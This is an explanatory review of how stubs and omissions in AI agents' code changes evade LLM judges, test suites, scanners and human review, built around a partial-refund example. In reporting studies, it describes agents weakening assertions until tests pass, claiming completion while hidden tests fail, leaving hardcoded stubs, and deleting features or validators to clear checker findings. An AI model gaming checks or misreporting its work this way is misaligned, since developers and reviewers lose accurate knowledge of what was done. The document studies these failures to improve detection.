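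Two of the designs showed the same pattern with a Gemini judge, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of these designs caught about a fifth of the omissions while flagging under 4% of complete notes, so the severity of the weakness varies between models. The Gemini judge also used reasoning, which its provider doesn't let users switch off, and this may explain some of the difference.

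### Why rewording and voting did not help

Telling a judge to look for omissions can help somewhat. Fox and colleagues tested a judge in commercial use whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". With that line, the judge flagged 16% of incomplete notes. The share fell to 13% when they deleted the line and rose to 26% when they told the judge to report omissions instead. All three versions flagged 12% of complete notes. When the judge compared an incomplete note with its complete version, it still scored only 0.56.

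Asking a judge eight times instead of once raised its score on omissions by 0.04 on average. Voting helps when a judge knows what to check and sometimes makes a random mistake. If the judge never thinks of the missing fact, all eight answers will miss it. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit when they had models write a list ten times and pooled the results. The pool contained at most 55% of the correct members.

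Fox and colleagues also used a program that rewrites a judge's instructions, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores better. The gains disappeared on consultations that the program hadn't used. One of the winning prompts included an instruction to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each of them. The judge couldn't do this because it was limited to a short answer without reasoning. When the researchers reran the prompt and allowed the judge to reason, it became one of the two methods that worked.

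### Listing the facts and checking each one

The other successful method splits the work into steps. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second step drops doubtful or repeated facts and grades the rest by importance. For each remaining fact, a judge then decides whether the note contains it. The program flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

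With a list of the facts the note should contain, the judge can answer specific questions, such as "does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?", instead of the open question "is anything missing?" A fact missing from the note still has its own line in the list, so the judge can compare that line with the note.

The table compares the two methods with the earlier designs. The last column assumes that one note in ten has an omission and applies the formula from the first section to the notes the judge accepts.

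| Judge | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Incomplete notes among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, score from 0 to 10, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Open question, yes or no, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% | 8.6% |
| Separate list, one check per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| List and checks in one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

Both methods did clearly better than the open question, but even the single prompt, the stronger of the two, missed more than six in ten omissions. It caught 59% of the critical omissions, and the separate list caught 40%. The single prompt produces only a score. The separate list costs about ten times as much per note, but each flag names the missing fact, so a doctor can check it in seconds.

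Judging each fact separately improved the results more than having the list did. When Fox and colleagues gave the list to an ordinary judge and still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.79. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with Qwen2.5 14B and the word rules. Its F1 was 0.40 when it listed the matching words, 0.53 when it marked every word as matching or not, and 0.76 when it answered about one word at a time.

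How the program combined the verdicts also strongly affected how many omissions it caught. Averaging them makes an omission hard to detect, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and incomplete ones contained 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, flagging those whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts, with the same rate of false alarms.

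The separate list is less effective at catching wrong content. When the researchers scored notes by the share of listed facts they contained, the result on added or altered content was only 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the best open question. A note can include an invented symptom and still contain every fact on the list. A team that checks for omissions this way still needs another check for wrong content.

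On 261 notes from commercial products, the separate list flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of the notes that a review panel had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with omissions and 44% of the cleared notes. Real notes leave out many small things, so thresholds that suited the constructed notes were far too strict. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with omissions and 5% of the cleared notes. Anyone who uses the method has to set the threshold on their own material.

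All of this evidence comes from medicine. Fox and colleagues tested no diffs or stubs, and they mostly measured omissions they had introduced themselves. A transcript also contains the facts that the note should record, whereas a software request often leaves much of the required behaviour unstated. The method may carry over to code, but the rates could be better or worse.

### Do people have the same difficulty?

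People and other animals learn a rule more easily when the presence of a feature gives the answer than when its absence does, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Someone sorting cards will usually discover "cards with a dot win" sooner than "cards without a dot win", though the cards are equally informative in both games. This suggests that human reviewers might also notice a wrong line more readily than a missing one, although the effect concerns learning rules from examples, and a reviewer who already knows the requirement is doing a different task.

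However, Fox and colleagues' literature review includes only one direct comparison of how often people catch omissions and factual errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors of both kinds in model-drafted replies to patients and asked physicians to review the replies. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught the two about equally often, roughly a quarter to a third of each, and suggest that the greater difficulty of noticing omissions may therefore be particular to machine judges.

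That is possible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a single experiment on short messages, in which physicians caught omissions and wrong statements at equal rates but missed most of both. Experience may have helped them with the omissions, since a doctor knows what a reply about a new medicine ought to mention. A developer who has built a payment system might likewise expect partial refunds without prompting, while a newcomer would not. Neither experiment nor theory gives the rate at which reviewers catch stubs.

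### A requirement checklist for the refund

For a code change, a list of requirements serves the same purpose as the list of facts. The developer asked for full refunds, partial refunds, and access for staff, so the reviewer looks for the line of code that implements each one. The next table shows this check for four of the forms the missing branch could take.

| Question | Not-implemented error | Hardcoded return | No amount parameter | Swallowed error |
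|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which line pays back the full price? | The call with `order.total` | The call with `order.total` | The call with `order.total` | The call with `order.total` |
| Which line pays back the amount that staff enter? | None | None | None | The call with `amount` |
| Which line lets staff reach the function? | None in the diff | None in the diff | None in the diff | None in the diff |

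A reviewer who reads the diff from top to bottom would notice the error message far more easily than the ordinary-looking `return "ok"`, and a missing parameter leaves nothing in the diff to notice. A reviewer who asks the second question gets the same answer for all three, because none of them has a line that pays out the amount. To answer the third question, the reviewer has to look in `shop/routes.py`.

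The list of requirements has to come from the request, and should preferably be written before anyone reads the diff. A list made from the agent's docstring would lack whatever the docstring leaves out. Models seem able to make such a list when the source states things outright. In a blind test, Fox and colleagues' extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, counting only the lists that passed a quality check.

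A judge shouldn't accept a mention of the feature as an answer. The docstring in the example promises refunds "in full or in part", and a judge looking for partial refunds may take those words as evidence. Fox and colleagues found this kind of case the hardest. When they removed a fact from its proper place but the note still stated it elsewhere, the separate list caught none of 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four. Asking the judge for the line of code that moves the money at least rules out the docstring.

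Making the list longer can lead the reviewer to flag complete work. The reviewer might add that a refund must not exceed the price, that the customer should receive an email, or that the sales figures should change. Some of these are real requirements that the developer forgot to mention, and others are made up. A simple version of the clinical method checked about 62 facts per consultation without sorting them, and flagged 98.7% of complete notes. When Fox and colleagues included less important facts in their rule as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the omissions but flagged 36% of complete notes. For the refund, a reasonable compromise is to block the merge if a stated requirement has no code, and to ask the developer about the rest.

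The checklist fails in the last column of the table. The version with the swallowed error contains a line that sends the amount to the payment provider, so a reviewer would tick off partial refunds, but only running the code would show whether the provider accepts the call.

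## Why passing tests and automatic scans let stubs through

A test that requested a partial refund from the payment provider and then checked the amount refunded would expose every form of the refund stub, including the swallowed error. But a reviewer can't tell from "All tests pass" whether the suite includes such a test or only tests that a stub would also pass.

### Tests that a stub can pass

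The agent's own two tests don't include a partial refund. Teams often look for gaps like this by measuring line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, but that measure is misleading here. The two tests run every line of the function except the `raise` in the version that raises an error, and every line in the hardcoded version, because full refunds also end at `return "ok"`. An agent that swaps the error for a false "ok" therefore increases the function's line coverage to 100%. Branch coverage, which measures whether each condition has been both true and false, would at least show that no test supplied an amount.

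A test can also replace the missing part with a mock, a stand-in that accepts any call and returns whatever the test's author chose. Suppose the staff page has a function that calls `orders.refund` and then displays a confirmation:

```python
def test_staff_page_confirms_partial_refund():
    with patch("shop.orders.refund", return_value="ok"):
        assert staff_page.submit(order_id=7, amount=15) == "Refund sent"
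```

This is a reasonable test of the staff page. But the real refund function never runs, so the test passes even if that function only raises an error.

The next two tests do run a partial refund:

```python
def test_partial_refund_returns_something():
    assert refund(paid_order(total=40), 15) is not None

def test_partial_refund_returns_ok():
    assert refund(paid_order(total=40), 15) == "ok"
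```

The first accepts any answer at all. The second looks stricter, but "ok" is exactly what the stub returns. To catch the stub, a test has to look at what the refund was for:

```python
def test_partial_refund_pays_out():
    order = paid_order(total=40)
    refund(order, 15)
    assert provider.refunded(order.charge_id) == 15
```

Here `provider` is the payment company's test system, which keeps its own record of refunds. A simpler test could replace only the payments module with a mock and check that `refund` called it with 15. That test would catch the hardcoded return value but miss the swallowed error, because the mock accepts a call that the real provider would reject.

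| What the test does | Not-implemented error | Hardcoded return | Swallowed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries only full refunds | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Replaces `refund` with a mock | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Checks that a partial refund returns something, or "ok" | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Replaces the payments module with a mock and checks the call | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Checks the provider's record | Fails | Fails | Fails |

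### Deleting a method to check its tests

Code coverage can't distinguish a test that checks a function from one that only runs it, but deleting the function's body and rerunning the test can. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a small Java calculator class. The class's only test adds 6 to a total that starts at 0, then checks that the total is even. The test runs every line and every branch. If `add` had no body, the total would stay at 0, which is also even, and the test would still pass.

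A method is pseudo-tested if at least one test runs it but no test fails when its body is removed. The program that finds these methods records which tests run each method, then removes one body at a time, in effect turning the method into a stub, and reruns the relevant tests. If the method has to return something, the program tries two fixed values in turn, such as 0 and 1, in case one of them happens to match the value a test checks for.

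In 14 open-source Java projects, the share of pseudo-tested methods ranged from 2% to 71%. It averaged 11% in the six projects with unit tests, which check a small piece of code, and 35% in the eight with system tests, which run large parts of the program and check the end result. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) repeated the work on 21 Java projects and found such methods in all of them. Of the 28,808 methods examined, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share in individual projects ranged from 1% to 46%.

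The tests behind these figures had ordinary faults. In the Apache Commons IO library, one method should write the same data to two outputs, and its test compared the outputs with each other. If the method wrote nothing, both outputs were empty and the test still passed. A test in Commons Collections was meant to check that a call raised an error, but it also passed if the call raised none. A test in Commons Codec ran a comparison on a list of name pairs but didn't check the results. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair in the list was wrong. The projects' developers accepted these corrections. But when developers from three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the researchers, they considered only 30 worth more tests.

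The deletion check can't identify a stub that is already present in an agent's new change. Emptying an empty method changes nothing, so both research tools skip methods without statements, and the one from Vera-Pérez and colleagues also skips methods that only return a constant. The check does show whether the tests would fail if a working function were replaced with a stub. If they wouldn't, their passing is no evidence that the function works.

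Deleting whole bodies also misses smaller gaps. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, removed single statements in 27 Java projects and found 722 that the tests ran but that could be removed without any test failing. Of these, 48% were in methods that had passed the whole-body check. The refund function would pass that check too, since both of the agent's tests fail if the body is gone. But if only the line that sends the full price to the payment provider is deleted, both tests still pass, because they check the return value and the order's status but not whether any money moves, even for a full refund.

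### Tests that an agent wrote

Ma and colleagues used a deletion check on agent-built software when they emptied the uncalled resize function. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) made the check part of a benchmark. In each of 90 tasks, an agent had to write tests for working code from an open-source project. The tests had to pass on that code, fail once the researchers replaced the relevant part with a stub that does nothing, and satisfy a checklist written by experts. The best system, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, met all the requirements in 44% of attempts. Many attempts failed on the checklist, so the share that failed on the stub alone must be well below the remaining 56%.

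In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that applies a rule to incoming mail. It ran the function on messages that the program had already seen, and asserted that the result was 0, that the function had made no calls and that two messages were still in the mailbox. A function whose entire body is `return 0` would pass all three assertions. The reference solution tested cases in which the function has to change something, such as deleting two of three messages. When Raghavendra and colleagues examined the top models' failures, they repeatedly found tests like GPT-5.4's, which covered a lot of code but had weak assertions.

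Things get worse if the code already contains the fault when the agent writes its tests. Test generators usually keep a new test only if it passes on the current code. A test that revealed a fault would fail, so the generator would rewrite it or throw it away. For the refund function that raises an error, a generator might settle on this:

```python
def test_partial_refund():
    with pytest.raises(NotImplementedError):
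        refund(paid_order(total=40), 15)
```

The test passes as long as the error occurs. It brings line coverage to 100%, and it will fail as soon as somebody implements partial refunds. It would be fine as a note to colleagues that the feature is unfinished, but in a pull request that promises partial refunds, another passing test adds to the false impression that they work.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call a test of this kind fault-enforcing, because it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. They planted small faults in 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most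 of the others gave the same result with or without the fault. An ordinary generator would reveal fewer faults, because it would discard tests that still failed after six rounds of repair, which they kept. The faults were small alterations to finished code, so the rates for stubs may differ, but the rule that a test must pass on the current code makes both stubs and small faults harder to find.

An agent can also loosen a test until it passes. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared mock-based tests written by language models with reference tests for the same code. The match in which faults the tests caught was weaker for coding agents than for the best models working without an agent's tools. The paper suggests that agents may drop or weaken assertions about mocks, such as how many times the code called them, to get the tests running. In the refund example, removing the check that `refund`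 called the payments module would let the hardcoded return through. However, all the agents ran on a DeepSeek model, so part of the gap may come from the model rather than from repeatedly repairing the tests.

An agent may also build the same misunderstanding into both its code and its tests. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks, in some runs with a one-page file of rules. One rule required the agent to do exactly what the task asked, but another required it to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex CLI added the keys although the tasks hadn't asked for them. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete with all tests passing. Its own tests did pass, but it passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. These were false successes rather than stubs,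 they came from only four repositories, and Dhuri wrote the hidden tests according to one reading of the conflicting rules. The other three agents scored about the same with and without the file.

One remedy is to break the code on purpose and see whether a test fails. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when a single agent has written the code and the tests and judged the result, and suggests having an agent introduce the faults. Some of these changes won't affect the program's behaviour, so a test that still passes isn't always weak. Guo and colleagues used a less strict check, requiring each new test to fail on the old code.

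### Wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests

Experienced developers also leave gaps in their tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real issue from an open-source Python project and counts the issue as solved if the agent's patch passes the tests that came with the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that software developers vetted for clear descriptions and suitable tests.

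Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked three agents' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and were certain that 28.6% were wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect.

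One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a certain setting, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The patch turned off the check under that setting, which removed the false error but also let through coordinates that really are imaginary.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing. One of them closely resembles the refund function. The task was to make seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing values when it fits a curve to x and y data. The benchmark's test had values missing from both. The agent's patch handled that case, but if x and y had different numbers of values left, it raised an error instead of doing the requested work, and no test reached that error.

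In the 26 Verified tasks where Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests, 15.7% of the passing patches were wrong. The figure was 28.4% in 23 such tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set. Both rates cover only tasks with a known gap in their tests, so neither applies to the benchmark as a whole. Some other patches were recorded as passing when they hadn't passed, because the program that processed the test log parsed some results incorrectly, for instance when a test's entry ran over two lines. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a later attempt to strengthen the benchmark's tests, distinguishes tests that don't run the changed code from tests that run it but accept a result that is only superficially right. The seaborn test belongs to the first group.

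These audits mostly measure incorrect code. Nearly half of the differences that Wang and colleagues classified came from similar but diverging implementations, and another 27% came from patches that changed more than the developers' fix did. The agents were also weaker than current ones, but Raghavendra and colleagues saw newer models pass tests while leaving work undone. In 70 of their tasks, agents had to restructure existing code without changing what it did. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the time if only the tests had counted. When a language model applied the experts' checklists, pass rates were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower, mainly because agents had left the restructuring half done or kept old definitions they should have removed.

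### Scanning the code for stubs

A scan reads the code without running it, so it doesn't depend on anyone having written a good test. The simplest kind searches for words:

```
grep -rnE "NotImplementedError|TODO|FIXME" shop/
```

This finds the refund function that raises an error, along with every abstract method and every old comment about a possible improvement. A scan that parses the code can ignore methods declared abstract. It can also look for empty function bodies, but some of these are legitimate, such as a base class method that does nothing unless a subclass overrides it.

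Constant returns are harder to scan for. A scan for functions that contain only a constant return would miss the hardcoded refund stub, because that function also contains the code for full refunds. A looser scan for functions that can return only one value would flag the stub, but it would also flag `cancel`, which is finished and always returns "ok". Many linters, programs that scan code for common mistakes, warn about unused parameters. They would catch a stub that never used `amount`, but this one compares `amount` with `None`, which counts as a use.

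A linter can flag `except Exception: pass` in the swallowed-error version, but it can't detect whether the provider rejects every call. It also can't flag a missing amount parameter, because it doesn't have the developer's request.

Scanners are also limited by the rules they come with. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) ran nine free scanners with their standard settings on 25 pull requests containing 31 planted violations of project rules. One file imported code from a layer it was supposed to be independent of, and one new command lacked the test that the project requires. The nine scanners caught 8 of the 31 violations between them. A commercial checker that had each project's rules caught all 31, though some only in part. The free scanners also reported nothing on the changed lines of five correct pull requests, so a clean report didn't distinguish correct changes from most of the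 faulty ones. The violations weren't stubs, but scanners also have no default rule for a requirement like "staff can refund part of an order".

### Removing the feature to clear the finding

Agents can also satisfy a checker without doing what the developer wanted. Wynter had three Claude models repair the 25 faulty pull requests, five times each. In one set of runs, the agent reviewed the change without the commercial checker's findings. In another, it received those findings, each with a location and a repair goal. The checker also reported when the agent had deleted a file that the pull request added, and Wynter ran a third set with this deletion check turned off. The agents couldn't compile code or run tests. The table shows how often, out of 125 runs, the agent eliminated the violation by removing the new feature, usually by deleting its file.

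| Model | Agent alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 (largest) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

A check only for whether the violation was gone would have counted 80% of Wynter's runs with Fable working alone as successes, but Fable repaired the code and kept the feature in 45%. It also removed the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests with nothing wrong. When given findings without the deletion check, Sonnet removed features about as often as when it worked alone, and Haiku removed them more often.

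The deletion check works on whole files, so an agent can get past it by removing the behaviour and keeping the file. Wynter compiled and inspected 851 runs first counted as repaired, including some in which the agent had worked from GitHub Copilot's review comments. Fifty didn't compile. In 21, the agent had satisfied the rule about layers by deleting a validator that the pull request was meant to add. Four, or about 0.5%, contained stubs. This direct count of stubs in agents' work is low, but these agents were repairing small features that somebody else had written, and an agent building a feature from nothing has more reason to leave a stub. Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, although the program that scored the runs didn't use it.

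The checker's omissions also affected the repairs. One pull request had broken four calls to a shared function, but the checker reported only one of them. Without the checker, Haiku fixed all four calls in each of its five runs. With the checker's findings, it fixed only the reported call in four of five runs. In those four runs, the checker then reported nothing more, although three calls were still broken.

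## How human reviewers come to approve AI-written changes too readily

A checker that reports no problems can also mislead the person who reads its result. By the time someone reviews the refund function, the tests have passed and an LLM judge may have approved it. Long before AI wrote pull requests, psychologists were studying automation bias, which includes people's tendency to check less for themselves when a machine has already given them an answer.

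### Following a machine's advice and relying on its silence

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people carry out a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and was usually but not always right. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events because the aid hadn't alerted them (errors of omission) and followed wrong recommendations that their instruments contradicted (errors of commission).

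*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, which makes errors of omission more likely. Even someone who looks at the instruments can make an error of commission by giving more weight to the machine's advice. The review found both kinds of error in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent them.

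In code review, a reviewer makes an error of commission by approving the refund function because the judge rated it complete. They make an error of omission if they never ask about partial refunds because no test failed and the judge's output flagged no problem. Errors of omission seem more likely with a stub, since a missing branch gives the reviewer nothing that contradicts the machine.

Two differences make it unsafe to apply the flight results directly to code review. Participants could read a correct instrument at a glance, while a reviewer has to go back to the request or run the code, which takes more effort and gives them more reason to skip the check. The flight aid also gave advice about a situation it hadn't created, whereas a coding agent writes the change, the tests and the report, so a reviewer who distrusts agents might be stricter than with a colleague's code. If a judge has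 also commented on the change, its comments are much closer to the flight aid's advice than the agent's own work is.

### Reviewing with a machine's comments at hand

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when a developer starts from a machine's review. They planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version, and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers did a third of the reviews without help and another third starting from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written that review but told the developers that a machine had produced it.

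ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. They reported more issues, 11.8 per review against 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They also concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed out, commenting on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for the developers without help. Starting from ChatGPT's reviews didn't save time or make developers more confident.

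This looks like the omission error. For example, ChatGPT missed a serious bug in a program that was meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8. Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments found few of the planted issues the comments left out, even though developers working alone found half of all the issues. When the list was complete, reviewers kept almost every entry and so reported nearly all of the planted issues, much as Guo and colleagues' models did when given a note naming the missing piece.

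The experiment was small, however. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding an issue was almost exactly zero, but the published standard error is compatible with anything from halving the odds to doubling them. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, and the developers reviewed whole programs instead of diffs.

Machine reviewers have also improved a great deal since. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave review agents 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that developers later confirmed. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. It did worse on a company's internal code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. A better machine reviewer leaves fewer defects for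 the person to find, but a person who looks mainly where the machine has commented may miss the remaining 28%.

### Whether the label "AI" changes the verdict

Knowing that a machine wrote the code could make reviewers either more trusting or more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises three experiments on this. In the largest, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 developers decide whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

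Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) found that 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. The machine was a repair tool that predated language models. N. Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 participants check and repair code from a language model. Those who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

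None of the three gives any evidence that the AI label itself makes people lenient. If reviewers approve AI-written changes too readily, the cause is more likely the complexity of the code, the number of changes awaiting review, or the reassuring material that comes with each change.

### Reviewers report being stricter

Developers say they are more careful with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. More than three quarters of the respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

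| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| They rewrite part of the logic as a check | 11.1% | 20.5% |
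| They block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They approve such a change and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

These answers suggest that many developers already know a passing test suite proves little. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same survey and reports that respondents wanted both evidence beyond the automatic tests and a person who would take responsibility for the code after the merge.

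But stricter review doesn't necessarily catch missing work. Respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. For AI-written changes, running the code rose from seventh to fifth, while working out the change's purpose from its description fell from first to fourth. Spending less time on an agent's description is sensible if the reviewer learns the purpose from the original request instead, but respondents didn't report a significant increase in checking code against the requirements. Much of the additional effort therefore seems to go into the code that is present. A developer can reason carefully through full refunds, rerun the agent's two tests, and still miss the stub.

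The survey also relies on self-reports, and asking about human and AI code side by side may encourage respondents to state a difference, although they could always answer that there was none. Observed behaviour gives the respondents' account some support. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. The reviewers may have been stricter with that code, or it may have needed more correction.

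### Changes that nobody else reads

On GitHub, many AI-assisted changes reach the main code without a comment from a second person. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of pull requests from the same projects over the same period: those opened by an agent's own account, by a person working with an agent, and by a person with no recorded agent. They also checked the project's history to see whether the person had written any of its existing code. The next table gives shares calculated from their counts.

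| Who opened the pull request | Share merged | Merged ones with no response from another person |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account | 55% | 2% |
| A person with an agent, who had code in the project | 73% | 60% |
| A person with an agent, who had none | 85% | 87% |
| A person without an agent, who had code in the project | 89% | 15% |
| A person without an agent, who had none | 78% | 23% |

Strangers to a project get the most feedback in traditional development but the least in the third row, where the average time to merge was only about four hours. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use agents mostly for easy tasks, but they didn't examine the tasks.

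Much of the difference between 2% and 87% may come from how GitHub records the work. If an agent opens a pull request from its own account, the developer who requested the change counts as another person, and any comment they make looks like a review. If that developer opens the pull request instead, GitHub doesn't record whether they read the agent's code, so someone in the third row may have checked every line before submitting it, or none.

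The same difficulty arises in the data from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). Of the agents' pull requests, 40.1% were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

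They also followed the figures for longer, and found that more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' comparison uses data from the earlier period, so its figures may be largely out of date, at least for open-source projects. But a recorded review only shows that someone responded, whether they carefully tested partial refunds or just clicked once.

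### Approval rises with experience

Reviewers might check less as they see more good changes from agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents within a seven-month period. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. When the researchers divided the reviews into tenths by experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half the reviewers became more approving, and just over a quarter became less. In the same projects, reviewers approved fewer human-written changes than before, which suggests that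 they weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That argument is weak, because better code from the agents would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The companies behind the agents updated them during those months, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time and found that experience mattered more, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as the months pass.

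A follow-up study, with two researchers from the first team, gives further reason to doubt that reviewers were losing interest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. The comments were about as long, varied and specific at the end as at the beginning, and just as likely to ask for something definite. If the reviewers had been losing interest, their comments should have become vaguer or more repetitive.

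The researchers found that the content of each person's comments changed over time, more than it would if the same comments were randomly reordered. That could as easily reflect a change in the topics under review as a loss of care. Their program for telling late comments from early ones reached an F1 of 0.74, while guessing "late" every time gives 0.71. The rise in approvals is real, but it isn't clear whether reviewers became careless or just had better code to review.

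### Polite comments and duplicated code

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined code quality by measuring duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. It compared each new function with the functions already in the project, using a model that represents code as a list of numbers so that similar functions get similar lists. Each pull request received the score of its most duplicative new function. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and human-written ones 0.15. Because the score is a maximum, a pull request that adds many functions will tend to score higher even if each function is no more duplicative than usual.

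They then used another model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, but also more often sad. Comments on people's work more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible code makes reviewers less careful, so duplicated code accumulates unnoticed.

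This is possible, but the evidence doesn't show it. Huang and colleagues didn't check whether reviewers had commented on the duplicates, and a reviewer can calmly demand a rewrite. People may also have less reason to get angry with a program than with a colleague. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the model was trained on general English and could be inaccurate on technical discussion. The finding about duplication does fit the earlier evidence on diffs, because the original function is usually in code that the reviewer doesn't see.

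### What a merge rate can't show

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code to 567 human-written ones by the same developers. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human-written ones. Most rejections had to do with the project, for example because someone had already found another solution or the change was too large, and only a minority concerned faults in the agent's code.

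Of the merged pull requests from Claude Code, 54.9% went in exactly as submitted. Developers revised the rest, and 47.7% of the revised ones included bug fixes, so someone found and fixed a bug before merging in about a fifth of all merged pull requests. Review, or the developers' own checking, evidently catches many bugs, but these figures don't measure how many defects remained.

A merge rate depends on how good the submissions are as well as on how well reviewers judge them. With the symbols from the first section, it is

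merge rate = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − r)

Suppose two teams each reject 10% of good changes. In the first team, 10% of submissions are stubs and reviewers accept 30% of those. In the second, 30% are stubs and reviewers accept 70% of those. Both teams merge 84% of submissions, but stubs make up 3.6% of the merged changes in the first team and 25% in the second.

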